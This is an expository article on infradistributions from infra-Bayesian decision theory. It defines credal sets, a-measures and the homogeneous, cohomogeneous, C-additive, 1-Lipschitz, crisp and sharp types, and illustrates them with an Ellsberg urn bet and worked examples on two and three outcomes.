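# Types of infradistribution, from crisp to fully general

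## What is an infradistribution?

An infradistribution is a mathematical object that represents the beliefs of an agent that can assign probabilities to some things but not to others. Ordinary decision theory values an option at its expected payoff under one probability distribution. An infradistribution contains many candidate evaluations of the option, and the agent uses the lowest. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alex Appel, who posts online as Diffractor, introduced the concept in 2020 as the basic object of infra-Bayesianism, their theory of learning and decision-making. *infra-Bayesianism*, an entry in the mathematics wiki nLab, describes infradistributions as a generalisation of the credal sets of imprecise probability theory, which in turn generalise probability distributions.

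### A bet on an urn

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player names a colour, draws one ball and wins $100 if the colour matches. Econport, an economics teaching site, describes this bet as a variant of a problem from Daniel Ellsberg. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) took up the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which numerical probabilities can represent, and "unmeasurable uncertainty", which they cannot. The bet involves both, because red has probability 1/3, while black has a probability somewhere between 0 and 2/3 and the player has no reason to think any value in that range likelier than another. Uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities is now called Knightian uncertainty.

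A Bayesian player would choose a single probability for black, perhaps 1/3 by symmetry. The alternative is to keep the whole range. If p is the probability of black, each p from 0 to 2/3 gives one distribution over red, black and yellow, (1/3, p, 2/3 − p). Together these distributions form a credal set, which Kosoy and Pathak (2026) define in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* as a nonempty closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and "closed" that it contains its limit points. Neither requirement affects decisions, because expected payoff is linear in the distribution, so adding mixtures and limits to a set never lowers its worst-case expected payoff.

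The player values each bet at its minimum expected payoff over the set of distributions and picks the bet with the highest value. Kosoy and Appel use the name "Murphy" for the imagined adversary who chooses the minimising distribution.

| Bet | Expected payoff given p | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| black | $100 × p | $0, at p = 0 |
| yellow | $100 × (2/3 − p) | $0, at p = 2/3 |
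| black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |
| red or yellow | $100 × (1 − p) | $33.33, at p = 2/3 |

This player prefers red to black, and also prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single probability p for black produces both preferences, since the first requires p below 1/3 and the second requires p above 1/3. Worst-case values also don't add up, since bets on black and on yellow are each worth nothing, but a bet on "black or yellow" is worth $66.67. Partial information shrinks the set. If the player learns that at least 15 balls are black, p must be at least 1/6, and the value of the bet on black rises to $16.67.

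These ideas predate infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak credit Isaac Levi with the term "credal set" and Peter Walley with a general theory of imprecise probability built around such sets, and they note that the worst-case rule follows from natural axioms on preferences. Kosoy and Appel wanted a way to use these sets as a learner's hypotheses.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

A Bayesian learner starts with a class of hypotheses and updates its confidence in each one as evidence comes in. The strongest guarantees for such learners assume that the true environment is in the class, an assumption called realizability. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa argue that this assumption fails for any agent acting in the real world. The world contains the agent itself and may contain other, more complex agents, so no hypothesis that the agent can compute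 describes the world completely.

Suppose a learner assumes it is watching independent flips of a coin with an unknown bias, but the actual sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The learner's estimate of the bias never settles. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that does not occur at all in the next run.

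Kosoy and Pathak describe a less contrived source of the same problem. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it, and if Alice plays such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

Infra-Bayesianism instead allows a hypothesis to describe only part of how the environment behaves. Diffractor and Vanessa give the example "every other bit is a 0" for a sequence of bits. This hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions over sequences in which the even-numbered bits, say, are all 0, and Murphy chooses the remaining bits. The hypothesis can be true of a source far too complicated to model in full, and a learner that discovers it can still get whatever payoff the regularity guarantees.

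### Mass and guaranteed utility

Credal sets are too narrow for a learner that has to update on evidence. An observation removes part of each distribution, which leaves different amounts of probability mass in different members of the set. The learner must also keep counting the payoff expected in the discarded part if its later choices are to agree with the plan it made beforehand.

The object that holds this extra data is the a-measure, short for affine measure. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who programmed a small agent on these principles, describe it as a pair (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution, the mass λ ≥ 0 scales it up or down, and b ≥ 0 is an amount of utility that the agent receives whatever happens. Given a payoff function f, which assigns a number to each outcome,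 write μ(f) for the expected value of f under μ. The a-measure values f at λμ(f) + b, and a set H of a-measures values it at the lowest figure that any member gives:

h(f) = min of λμ(f) + b over all (λμ, b) in H.

(Strictly, this is an infimum, since the values may get arbitrarily close to a lower bound without reaching it.) A credal set is the case where λ = 1 and b = 0 for every element.

Suppose a bet on one of two outcomes, black or yellow, pays a prize of 1. The a-measure A has λ = 1 and b = 0, and gives black a probability of 0.9. The a-measure B has λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, and gives black a probability of 0.1. One can read B as a situation in which the bet goes ahead half the time and the player otherwise collects the full prize.

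| Payoff | Under A | Under B | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if black | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 if yellow | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95 | 0.1 |
| always 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| always 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Murphy picks B against a bet on black and A against a bet on yellow.

Many different sets of a-measures produce the same h. Suppose we add to A and B a copy of B with its b raised from 0.5 to 0.7. The copy exceeds B by 0.2 on every payoff, so Murphy never picks it and no value changes. To avoid treating such sets as different beliefs, Kosoy and Appel add all these redundant a-measures by taking the set's upper completion, which contains, for each member (λμ, b), every pair (λμ, b + c) with c ≥ 0. Only the minimal points of the completed set affect expectations. These are the a-measures whose b cannot be lowered without leaving the set. For the closed convex set generated by A and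 B, the minimal points are A, B and the mixtures on the line segment between them. Aryal and colleagues store only the extreme minimal points, here A and B, much as one stores a polygon by its corners.

Normalisation fixes the scale. A probability distribution gives the constant payoff 0 the value 0 and the constant payoff 1 the value 1, and an infradistribution must do the same: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. In terms of the set, some a-measure has b = 0, some a-measure has λ + b = 1, and none has λ + b below 1. A set that misses these marks usually needs only a shift and a rescaling, which replace each (λμ, b) by

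(λμ, b − h(0)) / (h(1) − h(0)).

Suppose A's distribution had λ = 0.5 and b = 0.1, and B's had λ = 0.25 and b = 0.35. Then h(0) = 0.1 and h(1) = 0.6. Subtracting 0.1 from each b and then dividing each λ and b by 0.5 gives back A and B. The procedure fails when h(1) = h(0). In that case Murphy can hold the agent to the same value for every payoff between 0 and 1, so the agent's actions make no difference in the worst case. The corresponding failure in Bayesian updating is conditioning on an event of probability zero.

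An infradistribution over a space of outcomes is a set of a-measures that is convex, closed, normalised and equal to its own upper completion. The measures λμ that occur in it must also all lie in a compact set of measures. When there are finitely many outcomes, this technical condition means only that λ has an upper bound.

### The expectation functional

The rule h, which takes a payoff function and returns its worst-case value, is another way to present the same belief. Each infradistribution H determines an h by the formula above, and H can be recovered from h as the set of all a-measures that give every payoff function f at least the value h(f). Kosoy and Appel call this correspondence Legendre–Fenchel duality, after the operation from convex analysis that it uses, and it lets them prove a result using whichever of H and h is easier to work with.

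A functional h comes from an infradistribution when it meets five conditions.

- Monotone: if f′ pays at least as much as f in every outcome, then h(f′) ≥ h(f). A better payoff is never worth less.
- Concave: h(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ p·h(f) + (1 − p)·h(f′) for p between 0 and 1. Hedging never hurts.
- Normalised: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Belief has a fixed scale.
- Lipschitz: there is a constant K such that changing a payoff by at most ε in every outcome changes its value by at most Kε. Small changes in the stakes have limited effects, because λ has an upper bound across the minimal points.
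- Compact almost-support: for every ε > 0 there is a compact set of outcomes such that two payoffs which agree on it differ in value by at most ε times their largest difference elsewhere. Remote outcomes cannot matter much.

The urn illustrates concavity. A bet on black alone is worth $0, as is a bet on yellow alone, but an even mixture of the two, a ticket that pays $50 on either colour, is worth $33.33. Under an ordinary probability distribution, the mixture would be worth the average of the two bets, because expectation is linear. Conversely, a functional that meets the five conditions and is also linear is the expectation of a single probability distribution.

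Compact almost-support holds automatically when there are finitely many outcomes. It can fail on infinite spaces such as the natural numbers, where the compact sets are the finite ones. Complete ignorance about which natural number will come up fails the condition, because Murphy can choose a number outside any finite set. The condition therefore limits how much Knightian uncertainty one belief can contain.

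### Two ranges of payoffs

Kosoy and Appel published two versions of the theory, which differ in the payoff functions that h accepts. *Basic Inframeasure Theory* (August 2020) restricts payoffs to continuous functions with values between 0 and 1, over a compact space of outcomes. Its sequel, *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory*, allows any bounded continuous payoff, including negative ones, and non-compact spaces such as the real line. This extension added compact almost-support to the definition.

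The [0,1] version suits a bounded utility function, and normalisation looks natural in it because 0 and 1 are the worst and best possible payoffs. With unrestricted payoffs, the choice of 1 as the constant that must keep its value is more arbitrary, as Kosoy and Appel concede. They switched because the operations that combine infradistributions behave much better with the wider range; Appel gave up on the [0,1] version for this purpose after trying for a month to repair it. The wider range also simplifies the sets. With payoffs capped at 1, removing 0.2 of mass from an outcome lowers the expected payoff by at most 0.2, so raising b by 0.2 always makes up for it. The [0,1] version has to treat this combined change as harmless, which brings negative measures into the upper completion. Without the cap, raising b by 0.2 can be too little, and the only harmless change left is an increase in b.

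The same a-measures can therefore represent different beliefs in the two versions. For example, suppose a set contains a probability distribution μ and its double 2μ, the a-measure with λ = 2 and b = 0. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, 2μ never gives a lower value than μ, so it is redundant and the belief is μ. If payoffs are unrestricted, a constant payoff of −1 has value −1 under μ and −2 under 2μ, so 2μ is a minimal point and changes what the agent does.

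A theorem can also hold in one version and fail in the other. In the wider version, if h(c) = c for every real number c, then adding a constant to a bet raises its value by that constant. This can fail if h(c) = c only for constants between 0 and 1, as with the belief built from A and B. Under that belief, a ticket that pays 0.5 on black is worth 0.45, and the same ticket with a sure 0.5 added is worth 0.775 rather than 0.95. The belief does not meet the wider version's condition, since h(2) = 1.5.

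The definitions of the named types, from sharp and crisp to 1-Lipschitz, come from *Less Basic Inframeasure Theory* and assume the wider range of payoffs. According to a later edit to Diffractor and Vanessa's introduction, the notation of the original posts is obsolete. The symbol □X means all infradistributions over X in those posts, but only the credal sets in Kosoy and Pathak's paper.

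## How are the types defined, and which contain which?

Kosoy and Appel classify infradistributions by the mass λ and guaranteed utility b of each minimal point (λμ, b). The probability distribution μ affects the type only for sharp beliefs, so one can show the other types in a plane by plotting each minimal point at (λ, b), with λ on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. The belief about the urn is a credal set, so it occupies the single position (1, 0). The belief built from the a-measures A and B occupies the line segment from (1, 0) to (½, ½).

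| Type | Equation for h | Minimal points | Position in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| homogeneous | h(af) = a·h(f) for a ≥ 0 | b = 0 | the horizontal ray from (1, 0) to the right |
| cohomogeneous | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 | λ + b = 1 | the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1) |
| C-additive | h(c + f) = c + h(f) for every real c | λ = 1 | the vertical ray up from (1, 0) |
| 1-Lipschitz | changing a payoff by at most ε everywhere changes h by at most ε | λ ≤ 1 | the strip from λ = 0 to λ = 1 |
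| crisp | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) for every real c and a ≥ 0 | λ = 1 and b = 0 | the point (1, 0) |
| sharp | h(f) = the lowest f(x) for x in a compact set C | all probability distributions on C | the point (1, 0) |

### The region that normalisation leaves

Normalisation requires every minimal point to satisfy b ≥ 0 and λ + b ≥ 1, with at least one minimal point on the edge b = 0 and at least one on the edge λ + b = 1. These edges meet at (λ, b) = (1, 0).

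The same information can be shown on a graph of value against constant payoff. An a-measure gives a constant payoff c the value λc + b, whatever its μ is, so each minimal point becomes a straight line with slope λ and height b at c = 0. The height of the lowest line at c is h(c), which must be 0 at c = 0 and 1 at c = 1. Individual lines may pass above those two points but not below them.

### Homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive beliefs

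A belief is homogeneous (Kosoy and Appel write "homogenous") if multiplying a payoff by a ≥ 0 multiplies its value by a. For example, doubling the stakes of a bet doubles its value. A belief is homogeneous if every minimal point has b = 0, because multiplying f by a multiplies each candidate value λμ(f) by a, including the lowest.

The converse uses the fact that the set H contains exactly those a-measures that give every payoff f at least the value h(f). Take any (λμ, b) in the set of a homogeneous belief. It gives the payoff af at least the value h(af), which equals a·h(f). Dividing by a gives

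h(f) ≤ λμ(f) + b/a.

This holds for every a > 0, and b/a shrinks towards 0 as a grows, so h(f) ≤ λμ(f) for every f. The a-measure (λμ, 0) therefore belongs to the set, and (λμ, b) can be minimal only if b = 0. Kosoy and Appel give a geometric proof in *LBIT Proofs 1*, one of the proof collections that accompany their definitions. They treat each minimal point as a hyperplane that touches the graph of h from above, and use the Hahn–Banach theorem to show that if b > 0, some lower hyperplane still lies on or above the graph.

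Cohomogeneity gives the payoff 1 the role that 0 has in homogeneity. Its equation is easier to read with a 1 subtracted from both sides:

h(1 + af) − 1 = a·(h(1 + f) − 1).

Here f is a deviation from a constant payoff of 1. If one doubles the deviation in every outcome, the value moves twice as far from 1. A minimal point with λ + b = 1 gives 1 + af the value λ + aλμ(f) + b = 1 + aλμ(f), whose distance from 1 is proportional to a, so the equation holds when all the minimal points are of this kind. For the converse, dividing by a as before gives

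h(1 + f) − 1 ≤ λμ(f) + (λ + b − 1)/a

for every (λμ, b) in the set. The last term vanishes as a grows, which leaves h(1 + f) ≤ 1 + λμ(f). The right-hand side is exactly the value that the a-measure (λμ, 1 − λ) gives to 1 + f. That a-measure therefore belongs to the set, and a minimal point with the same measure λμ must have b = 1 − λ. (Setting f = −1 shows that 1 − λ is not negative, since h(0) = 0.)

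A belief is C-additive if adding a constant to a payoff adds the same constant to its value. If every minimal point has λ = 1, each candidate value of c + f is c + μ(f) + b, so the constant comes out of the minimum. Setting f = 0 then gives h(c) = c. Conversely, h(c) = c for every real c is enough to force λ = 1, because any (λμ, b) in the set must satisfy λc + b ≥ c for all c. This inequality fails for very negative c if λ is greater than 1, and for very large c if λ is less than 1.

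The three conditions have simple descriptions on that graph. The lines of a homogeneous belief all have height 0 at c = 0, the lines of a cohomogeneous belief all have height 1 at c = 1, and the lines of a C-additive belief all have slope 1. Only the diagonal meets two of these requirements, and it also meets the third. In the λ–b plane, this is the fact that b = 0, λ + b = 1 and λ = 1 are three lines through the single point (1, 0):

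- If b = 0 and λ + b = 1, then λ = 1.
- If b = 0 and λ = 1, then λ + b = 1.
- If λ + b = 1 and λ = 1, then b = 0.

A belief that has any two of the three properties therefore has all its minimal points at (1, 0), which makes it crisp.

### Crisp beliefs

The equation for crisp beliefs, h(c + af) = c + a·h(f), is equivalent to homogeneity and C-additivity together. Setting c = 0 gives homogeneity, and setting a = 1 gives C-additivity. Conversely, h(c + af) = c + h(af) by C-additivity, and h(af) = a·h(f) by homogeneity.

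This equation also shows how much each type depends on the scale used to measure utility. Under a crisp belief, neither the zero point nor the unit matters, as with ordinary expected utility. Doubling all the payoffs or adding 10 to each doesn't change which of two bets an agent prefers. Under a homogeneous belief, changing the unit preserves all preferences, but moving the zero point may not. The reverse holds under a C-additive belief. Under a cohomogeneous belief, preferences are guaranteed to survive only changes of scale that keep the payoff 1 fixed, such as doubling every payoff's distance from 1.

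A crisp belief is a credal set. Up to technical conditions on infinite spaces, its functional h is what Walley calls a lower prevision. He reads h(f) as the highest price a person would pay for the gamble f. Shige Peng's nonlinear expectations correspond to the same type.

A crisp belief also determines an upper prevision, −h(−f), which is the highest expected payoff of f under any distribution in the set. For the $100 bet on black, the lower prevision is $0 and the upper prevision is $66.67. When b is positive, the change of sign turns the guaranteed utility into a guaranteed loss, so the optimistic counterpart of the belief is no longer a set of a-measures. Kosoy and Appel define a mirror-image object, the ultradistribution, for optimistic uncertainty in general.

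### 1-Lipschitz beliefs

A belief is 1-Lipschitz if changing a payoff by at most ε in every outcome never changes its value by more than ε. This is equivalent to λ ≤ 1 at every minimal point. Changing a payoff by at most ε changes its value under an a-measure by at most λε. If λ ≤ 1 at every minimal point, none of the values they give moves by more than ε, so the lowest doesn't either. Conversely, suppose the belief is 1-Lipschitz and its set contains (λμ, b). Since h(0) = 0, the constant payoff −c has a value of at least −c for every c > 0. The a-measure must then satisfy −λc + b ≥ −c, or b ≥ (λ − 1)c, which holds for every c > 0 only if λ ≤ 1.

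The strip λ ≤ 1 contains both the cohomogeneous segment and the C-additive ray, so beliefs of those two types are always 1-Lipschitz. The strip meets the homogeneous ray only at the ray's endpoint, λ = 1, because b = 0 on that ray and normalisation then requires λ ≥ 1. A belief that is both homogeneous and 1-Lipschitz is therefore crisp.

The proofs for all of these types move between h and its set H, but Appel later found a gap in the original proof that this is possible on infinite spaces. For example, the functional that gives a sequence of payoffs f(0), f(1), f(2), … its lower limit, the lowest level to which the payoffs keep returning, is monotone, concave, normalised and 1-Lipschitz, but no set of a-measures produces it. Suppose the n-th in a series of bets pays 0 on the numbers from 0 to n and 1 on all larger numbers. The functional gives every bet the value 1. Any set that produced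 it would have to contain an a-measure with b at or near 0, because h(0) = 0. Under that a-measure, the value of the n-th bet shrinks towards b as n grows, because the mass beyond n shrinks towards 0, so the set could not give every bet the value 1.

The definition of an infradistribution already excludes this functional, because it lacks compact almost-support. Functionals that do have compact almost-support correspond to sets of a-measures, so the definitions of the types remain valid after the correction. In the same revision, Appel added the 1-Lipschitz condition to the basic definition and relaxed normalisation to h(0) ≥ 0. A homogeneous belief with λ above 1 is not an infradistribution under this later definition.

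### A branching order

The implications between the types do not form a ladder from weakest to strongest:

- Every sharp belief is crisp.
- Every crisp belief is homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive.
- Every cohomogeneous belief is 1-Lipschitz, and so is every C-additive belief.
- Every homogeneous belief is an infradistribution, but it is 1-Lipschitz only if it is crisp.

A theorem about all 1-Lipschitz beliefs applies to the cohomogeneous, C-additive, crisp and sharp ones, but a theorem about C-additive beliefs applies to a cohomogeneous belief only if that belief is crisp.

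All the inclusions are strict, and examples with two outcomes, 0 and 1, are enough to show this. A payoff function f then consists of the two numbers f(0) and f(1). Each of the following beliefs has at most two extreme minimal points, and every other minimal point is a mixture of them. Only the extreme points need checking, because if points meet one of the conditions on λ and b, so does any mixture of them.

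| h(f) | (λ, b) at the extreme points | h(−1) | h(½) | h(3) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(3f(0), f(1)) | (3, 0) and (1, 0) | −3 | ½ | 3 | homogeneous |
| min(f(1), ½f(0) + ½) | (1, 0) and (½, ½) | −1 | ½ | 2 | cohomogeneous |
| min(f(1), f(0) + ½) | (1, 0) and (1, ½) | −1 | ½ | 3 | C-additive |
| min(f(1), ½f(0) + 1) | (1, 0) and (½, 1) | −1 | ½ | 2½ | 1-Lipschitz only |
| min(2f(0), ½f(1) + ½) | (2, 0) and (½, ½) | −2 | ¾ | 2 | none of the named types |
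| min(¾f(0) + ¼f(1), ¼f(0) + ¾f(1)) | (1, 0) for both | −1 | ½ | 3 | crisp, not sharp |

Under the homogeneous example, lowering a constant payoff from 0 to −1 lowers its value by 3, so this belief is not 1-Lipschitz and therefore neither cohomogeneous nor C-additive. Under the cohomogeneous example, a constant payoff of 3 is worth 2. C-additivity would require a value of 3, and so would homogeneity, since h(1) = 1.

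The C-additive example values every constant payoff at that constant, as a crisp belief does, so only a varying payoff can distinguish the two. A ticket that pays 1 on outcome 1 and nothing on outcome 0 is worth min(1, ½) = ½. Doubling the prize leaves the value at min(2, ½) = ½, so the belief is not homogeneous and therefore not crisp. It is not cohomogeneous either, because a belief that is both C-additive and cohomogeneous is crisp.

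The ticket is also worth ½ under the cohomogeneous example. The two beliefs disagree if the ticket pays −1 instead of 0 on outcome 0. This change doubles the gap between the ticket's payoff on that outcome and a constant payoff of 1, from 1 to 2. Under the cohomogeneous example, the ticket's value falls from ½ to 0, so its distance from 1 also doubles. Under the C-additive example, the value falls to −½, so its distance from 1 triples.

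The belief that belongs to none of the named types also contains no ordinary probability distribution, which would be a point with λ = 1 and b = 0. The line between its points (2, 0) and (½, ½) passes above (1, 0). Beliefs of every named type do contain an ordinary distribution. A homogeneous belief has a minimal point with λ + b = 1, and b = 0 there, so λ = 1. A 1-Lipschitz belief has a minimal point with b = 0, where λ must be at least 1 and at most 1. An ordinary distribution in the set caps the value of each payoff at its expectation under that distribution, so a constant payoff of ½ can be worth at most ½. The belief outside the named types has no such cap, and the same payoff is worth ¾ under it.

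### Sharp beliefs

Someone with a sharp belief knows which outcomes are possible but nothing about how likely they are. The possible outcomes form a compact set C, and the value of a payoff f is its lowest value on C. The hypothesis "every other bit is a 0" is sharp, and its C is the set of all sequences with a 0 in each of the fixed positions. The belief about the urn is crisp but not sharp, because the player knows that red has probability 1/3.

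The minimal points of a sharp belief are all the probability distributions on C. The expected payoff under any such distribution is an average of the values of f on C, so it cannot fall below the lowest of them, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst outcome in C reaches that value. The set of distributions on C therefore produces the functional of the sharp belief. Since each functional comes from only one infradistribution, the two descriptions define the same one. C is a set of outcomes and need not be convex, because the convexity requirement applies to the set of distributions.

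When there are finitely many outcomes, a crisp belief is sharp exactly when the lowest probability of every event is either 0 or 1. A sharp belief contains all the distributions on some set C, so the lowest probability of an event is 1 if the event includes all of C and 0 otherwise. For the converse, let C be the set of outcomes that have positive probability under at least one distribution in the belief. If x is in C, the lowest probability of "not x" is below 1 and must therefore be 0, so the belief contains the distribution that puts all its probability on x. By convexity the belief contains all the distributions on C, and by the choice of C it contains no others. The crisp example with weights ¼ and ¾ is not sharp, because the lowest probability of each outcome is ¼.

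Kosoy and Appel compare sharp beliefs to point masses, the probability distributions that make a single outcome certain. A point mass is an extreme point of the space of probability distributions, meaning it is not a mixture of other distributions. Sharp beliefs are likewise extreme points of the space of crisp beliefs. Mixing crisp beliefs with given weights means averaging their functionals with those weights. In terms of sets, the mixture consists of every weighted average that takes one distribution from each belief.

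The proof in *LBIT Proofs 1* supposes that a sharp belief with possible outcomes C is a mixture of several crisp beliefs, each with positive weight. No component can contain a distribution that gives positive probability to outcomes outside C, because the mixture would then contain one too. Now take any outcome x in C. The mixture contains the point mass on x, so this point mass is an average of one distribution from each component. An average can put all its probability on x only if everything in it does so. Every component therefore contains the point mass on x, for each x in C, and by convexity and closure it contains all the distributions on C. Each component is thus identical to the sharp belief. (The heading of the proposition omits the word "crisp", but the argument considers only crisp components.)

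With two outcomes, 0 and 1, each crisp belief is an interval [p, q] of probabilities for outcome 1, and mixing beliefs averages the endpoints. Plotted by their endpoints, the beliefs fill a triangle. Its corners are the three sharp beliefs: certainty of outcome 0 at [0, 0], certainty of outcome 1 at [1, 1] and complete ignorance at [0, 1]. Every belief [p, q] is a mixture of these three, with weights 1 − q, p and q − p respectively. For example, the interval [¼, ¾] gives weight ¼ to each certainty and ½ to ignorance, so its functional is ¼f(0) + ¼f(1) + ½·min(f(0), f(1)).

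Kosoy and Appel thought it almost certain that larger spaces have extreme points that are not sharp. Three outcomes are enough for an example. Let T be the crisp belief that contains every distribution giving no outcome a probability above ½. Its functional averages the two lowest of the three payoffs, and its corners are the three distributions that give ½ to each of two outcomes. T is not sharp, because the combined probability of any two outcomes is at least ½ and can be exactly ½.

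Suppose T is a mixture of two crisp beliefs P and Q. The lowest probability of each outcome is 0 in T, so it must also be 0 in P and Q. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the highest probabilities of the outcomes in P. P contains a distribution that gives outcome 1 probability 0, and the other two probabilities in that distribution add up to 1, so u₂ + u₃ is at least 1. The same holds for every other pair, and for Q. In T, each highest probability is ½, so each pair adds up to exactly 1. The highest probabilities in T are weighted averages of those in P and Q, so every pair in P and Q must also add up to exactly 1, which means each highest probability is ½. The distribution in P that gives outcome 1 probability 0 must then give ½ to each of the other two outcomes, and the same argument yields the other corners of T. P therefore contains all of T and nothing outside it, and so does Q, which makes T an extreme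 point.

When the space of outcomes is compact, the sharp, crisp and cohomogeneous beliefs each form a compact space, so every sequence of beliefs of one type has a subsequence that converges to a belief of that type. Kosoy and Appel first proved this for a measure of distance that Appel's revision replaced. The result still holds under the revised definition, because all the 1-Lipschitz beliefs over a compact space form a compact space, and each of the three types is a closed subset of it.

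## What does each type claim about the world?

Someone who holds the crisp belief about the urn claims that the true distribution over colours gives red a probability of 1/3. If the claim is true, every bet f has an expected payoff of at least h(f). If it is false, for example because the urn holds 60 red balls, a bet's expected payoff may be lower than h(f). Diffractor and Vanessa present the guarantees of infra-Bayesianism as lower bounds of this kind, which an agent will exceed when no adversary is choosing its environment.

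A belief with λ ≠ 1 or b > 0 is harder to read as a claim about the world, since no urn has a distribution of colours that adds up to ½. Kosoy explained in the comments on the introduction to the sequence that a crisp belief gives the agent a lower bound on its expected utility if the true distribution is in the set, and no guarantee otherwise. With a non-crisp belief, she wrote, the lower bound varies with the true distribution.

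The bound follows from the definition of the set H. Suppose μ is the true distribution and H contains (λμ, b), with λ > 0. Every a-measure in H values f at h(f) or more, so λμ(f) + b ≥ h(f), and therefore

μ(f) ≥ (h(f) − b)/λ.

Under the belief built from the a-measures A and B, a bet on black has a value of 0.55. If A's distribution is the true one, the expected payoff is guaranteed to be at least 0.55, and it is actually 0.9. If B's distribution is the true one, the guarantee is much weaker, at (0.55 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.1, which equals the probability of black under that distribution.

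### Degrees of membership

Kosoy therefore proposed reading a non-crisp belief as a fuzzy property of the true distribution. Things can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree between 0 and 1, as people can be more or less tall. A credal set has a sharp boundary, hence the name "crisp". She added that homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive beliefs each have a formal membership function, but did not show how to construct it. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one can read the function off the minimal points.

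| Type | Degree of membership d of a distribution μ | Guarantee if μ is true |
|---|---|---|
| homogeneous | 1/λ, for the smallest λ with (λμ, 0) in the set | μ(f) ≥ d·h(f) |
| cohomogeneous | the largest λ with (λμ, 1 − λ) in the set | 1 − μ(f) ≤ (1 − h(f))/d |
| C-additive | 1/(1 + b), for the smallest b with (μ, b) in the set | μ(f) ≥ h(f) − b |

A distribution has degree 0 if the set contains no such a-measure for it, and the agent has no guarantee if that distribution is the true one. Normalisation ensures that each of these beliefs has at least one distribution with degree d = 1, for which the agent is guaranteed the full h(f).

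Under a homogeneous belief, a low degree reduces the guaranteed payoff by a factor. Under a cohomogeneous belief, it multiplies the permitted loss, which is the shortfall from the best payoff of 1. Under a C-additive belief, it lowers the guarantee by a fixed amount of utility, b. That amount depends on the unit of utility, so 1/(1 + b) is one of many ways to convert it into a degree.

The cohomogeneous case is easy to picture using the "homogeneous ultracontribution" from *infra bayesian logic*. This is a nonempty closed convex set of measures, each with total mass at most 1, that contains every measure smaller than one of its members. If each measure λμ stands for the a-measure (λμ, 1 − λ), the degree of a distribution μ is the largest λ for which λμ is in the set. Including the smaller measures changes no values, because Murphy maximises expected loss and a smaller measure never gives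 a larger one. The definition does not require any distribution to have degree 1, so it covers some beliefs that normalisation excludes.

Under all three membership functions, a mixture of two distributions has at least the lower of their two degrees. For example, suppose a homogeneous belief contains λ₁μ₁ and λ₂μ₂. By convexity, it also contains a multiple of the even mixture of μ₁ and μ₂, with mass equal to the harmonic mean of λ₁ and λ₂. This mass is at least the smaller of λ₁ and λ₂, so the even mixture has at least the lower of the two degrees. The distributions above any given degree therefore form a convex set, and one can picture the belief as nested credal sets with the full members in the innermost set.

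The restriction on payoffs matters for homogeneous and cohomogeneous beliefs. If a homogeneous belief contains both μ and 2μ, the smallest λ is 1, so the membership function omits 2μ, which can matter when payoffs are negative. Fully describing the belief over all payoffs therefore requires both the smallest and the largest λ for each distribution. The same is true of a cohomogeneous belief if payoffs can exceed 1. A C-additive belief needs only b, whatever the payoffs.

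The general type has no single degree because λ and b can vary independently, even for one distribution. For example, the set for the belief h(f) = min(2μ(f), ½μ(f) + ½) contains both (2μ, 0) and (½μ, ½). If μ is true, the first a-measure guarantees an expected payoff of h(f)/2, and the second guarantees 2h(f) − 1. The first guarantee is better for a bet with h(f) = 0.5 (0.25 versus 0), but the second is better for a bet with h(f) = 0.9 (0.8 versus 0.45). No single number for μ gives the right guarantee in both cases. Beliefs that are only 1-Lipschitz can have the same problem.

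### What λ and b could stand for

Kosoy and Appel also read the two parameters more literally. They treat b as utility already secured, and a mass below 1 can stand for a chance that the experiment never starts, in which case the agent doesn't draw from μ.

Cohomogeneous beliefs fit this reading best. The agent faces μ with probability λ and goes straight to Nirvana, an artificial outcome worth 1, with probability 1 − λ. The a-measure (λμ, 1 − λ) is then an ordinary probability distribution over the original outcomes plus Nirvana. A cohomogeneous belief becomes a credal set on this larger space, and it again claims that the true distribution is in the set.

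Of the other types, C-additive beliefs allow guaranteed utility but require proper probability distributions. Homogeneous beliefs allow measures of any size but no guaranteed utility.

The literal reading has trouble with λ above 1, since an experiment cannot start with a probability of 3. Kosoy and Appel ask what such a mass means but leave the question open. The membership reading gives an answer, at least for homogeneous beliefs and non-negative payoffs. A mass of 3 means that a distribution is a one-third member, and the agent accepts a third of the usual guarantee if that distribution is true.

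### A bet that no crisp belief recommends

Kosoy gave an example with a mass of 3 to show that non-crisp beliefs can lead to different behaviour. There are two outcomes, 0 and 1, and the distributions δ₀ and δ₁ make outcomes 0 and 1 certain, respectively. The belief is the homogeneous one generated by 3δ₀ and δ₁, so h(f) = min(3f(0), f(1)). The agent has half a dollar, values money linearly, and can bet any part of it on either outcome at even odds.

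If it stakes x on outcome 1, it ends up with ½ + x on outcome 1 and ½ − x on outcome 0. The value of the bet is

min(3(½ − x), ½ + x).

The first term falls as x rises and the second grows, so the best stake is where they meet, at x = ¼.

| Stake on outcome 1 | Wealth if 0 | Wealth if 1 | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 0.50 |
| $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.75 | 0.75 |
| $0.50 | $0 | $1 | 0 |

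Betting on outcome 0 only lowers the value, because it reduces f(1), which is already the lower term.

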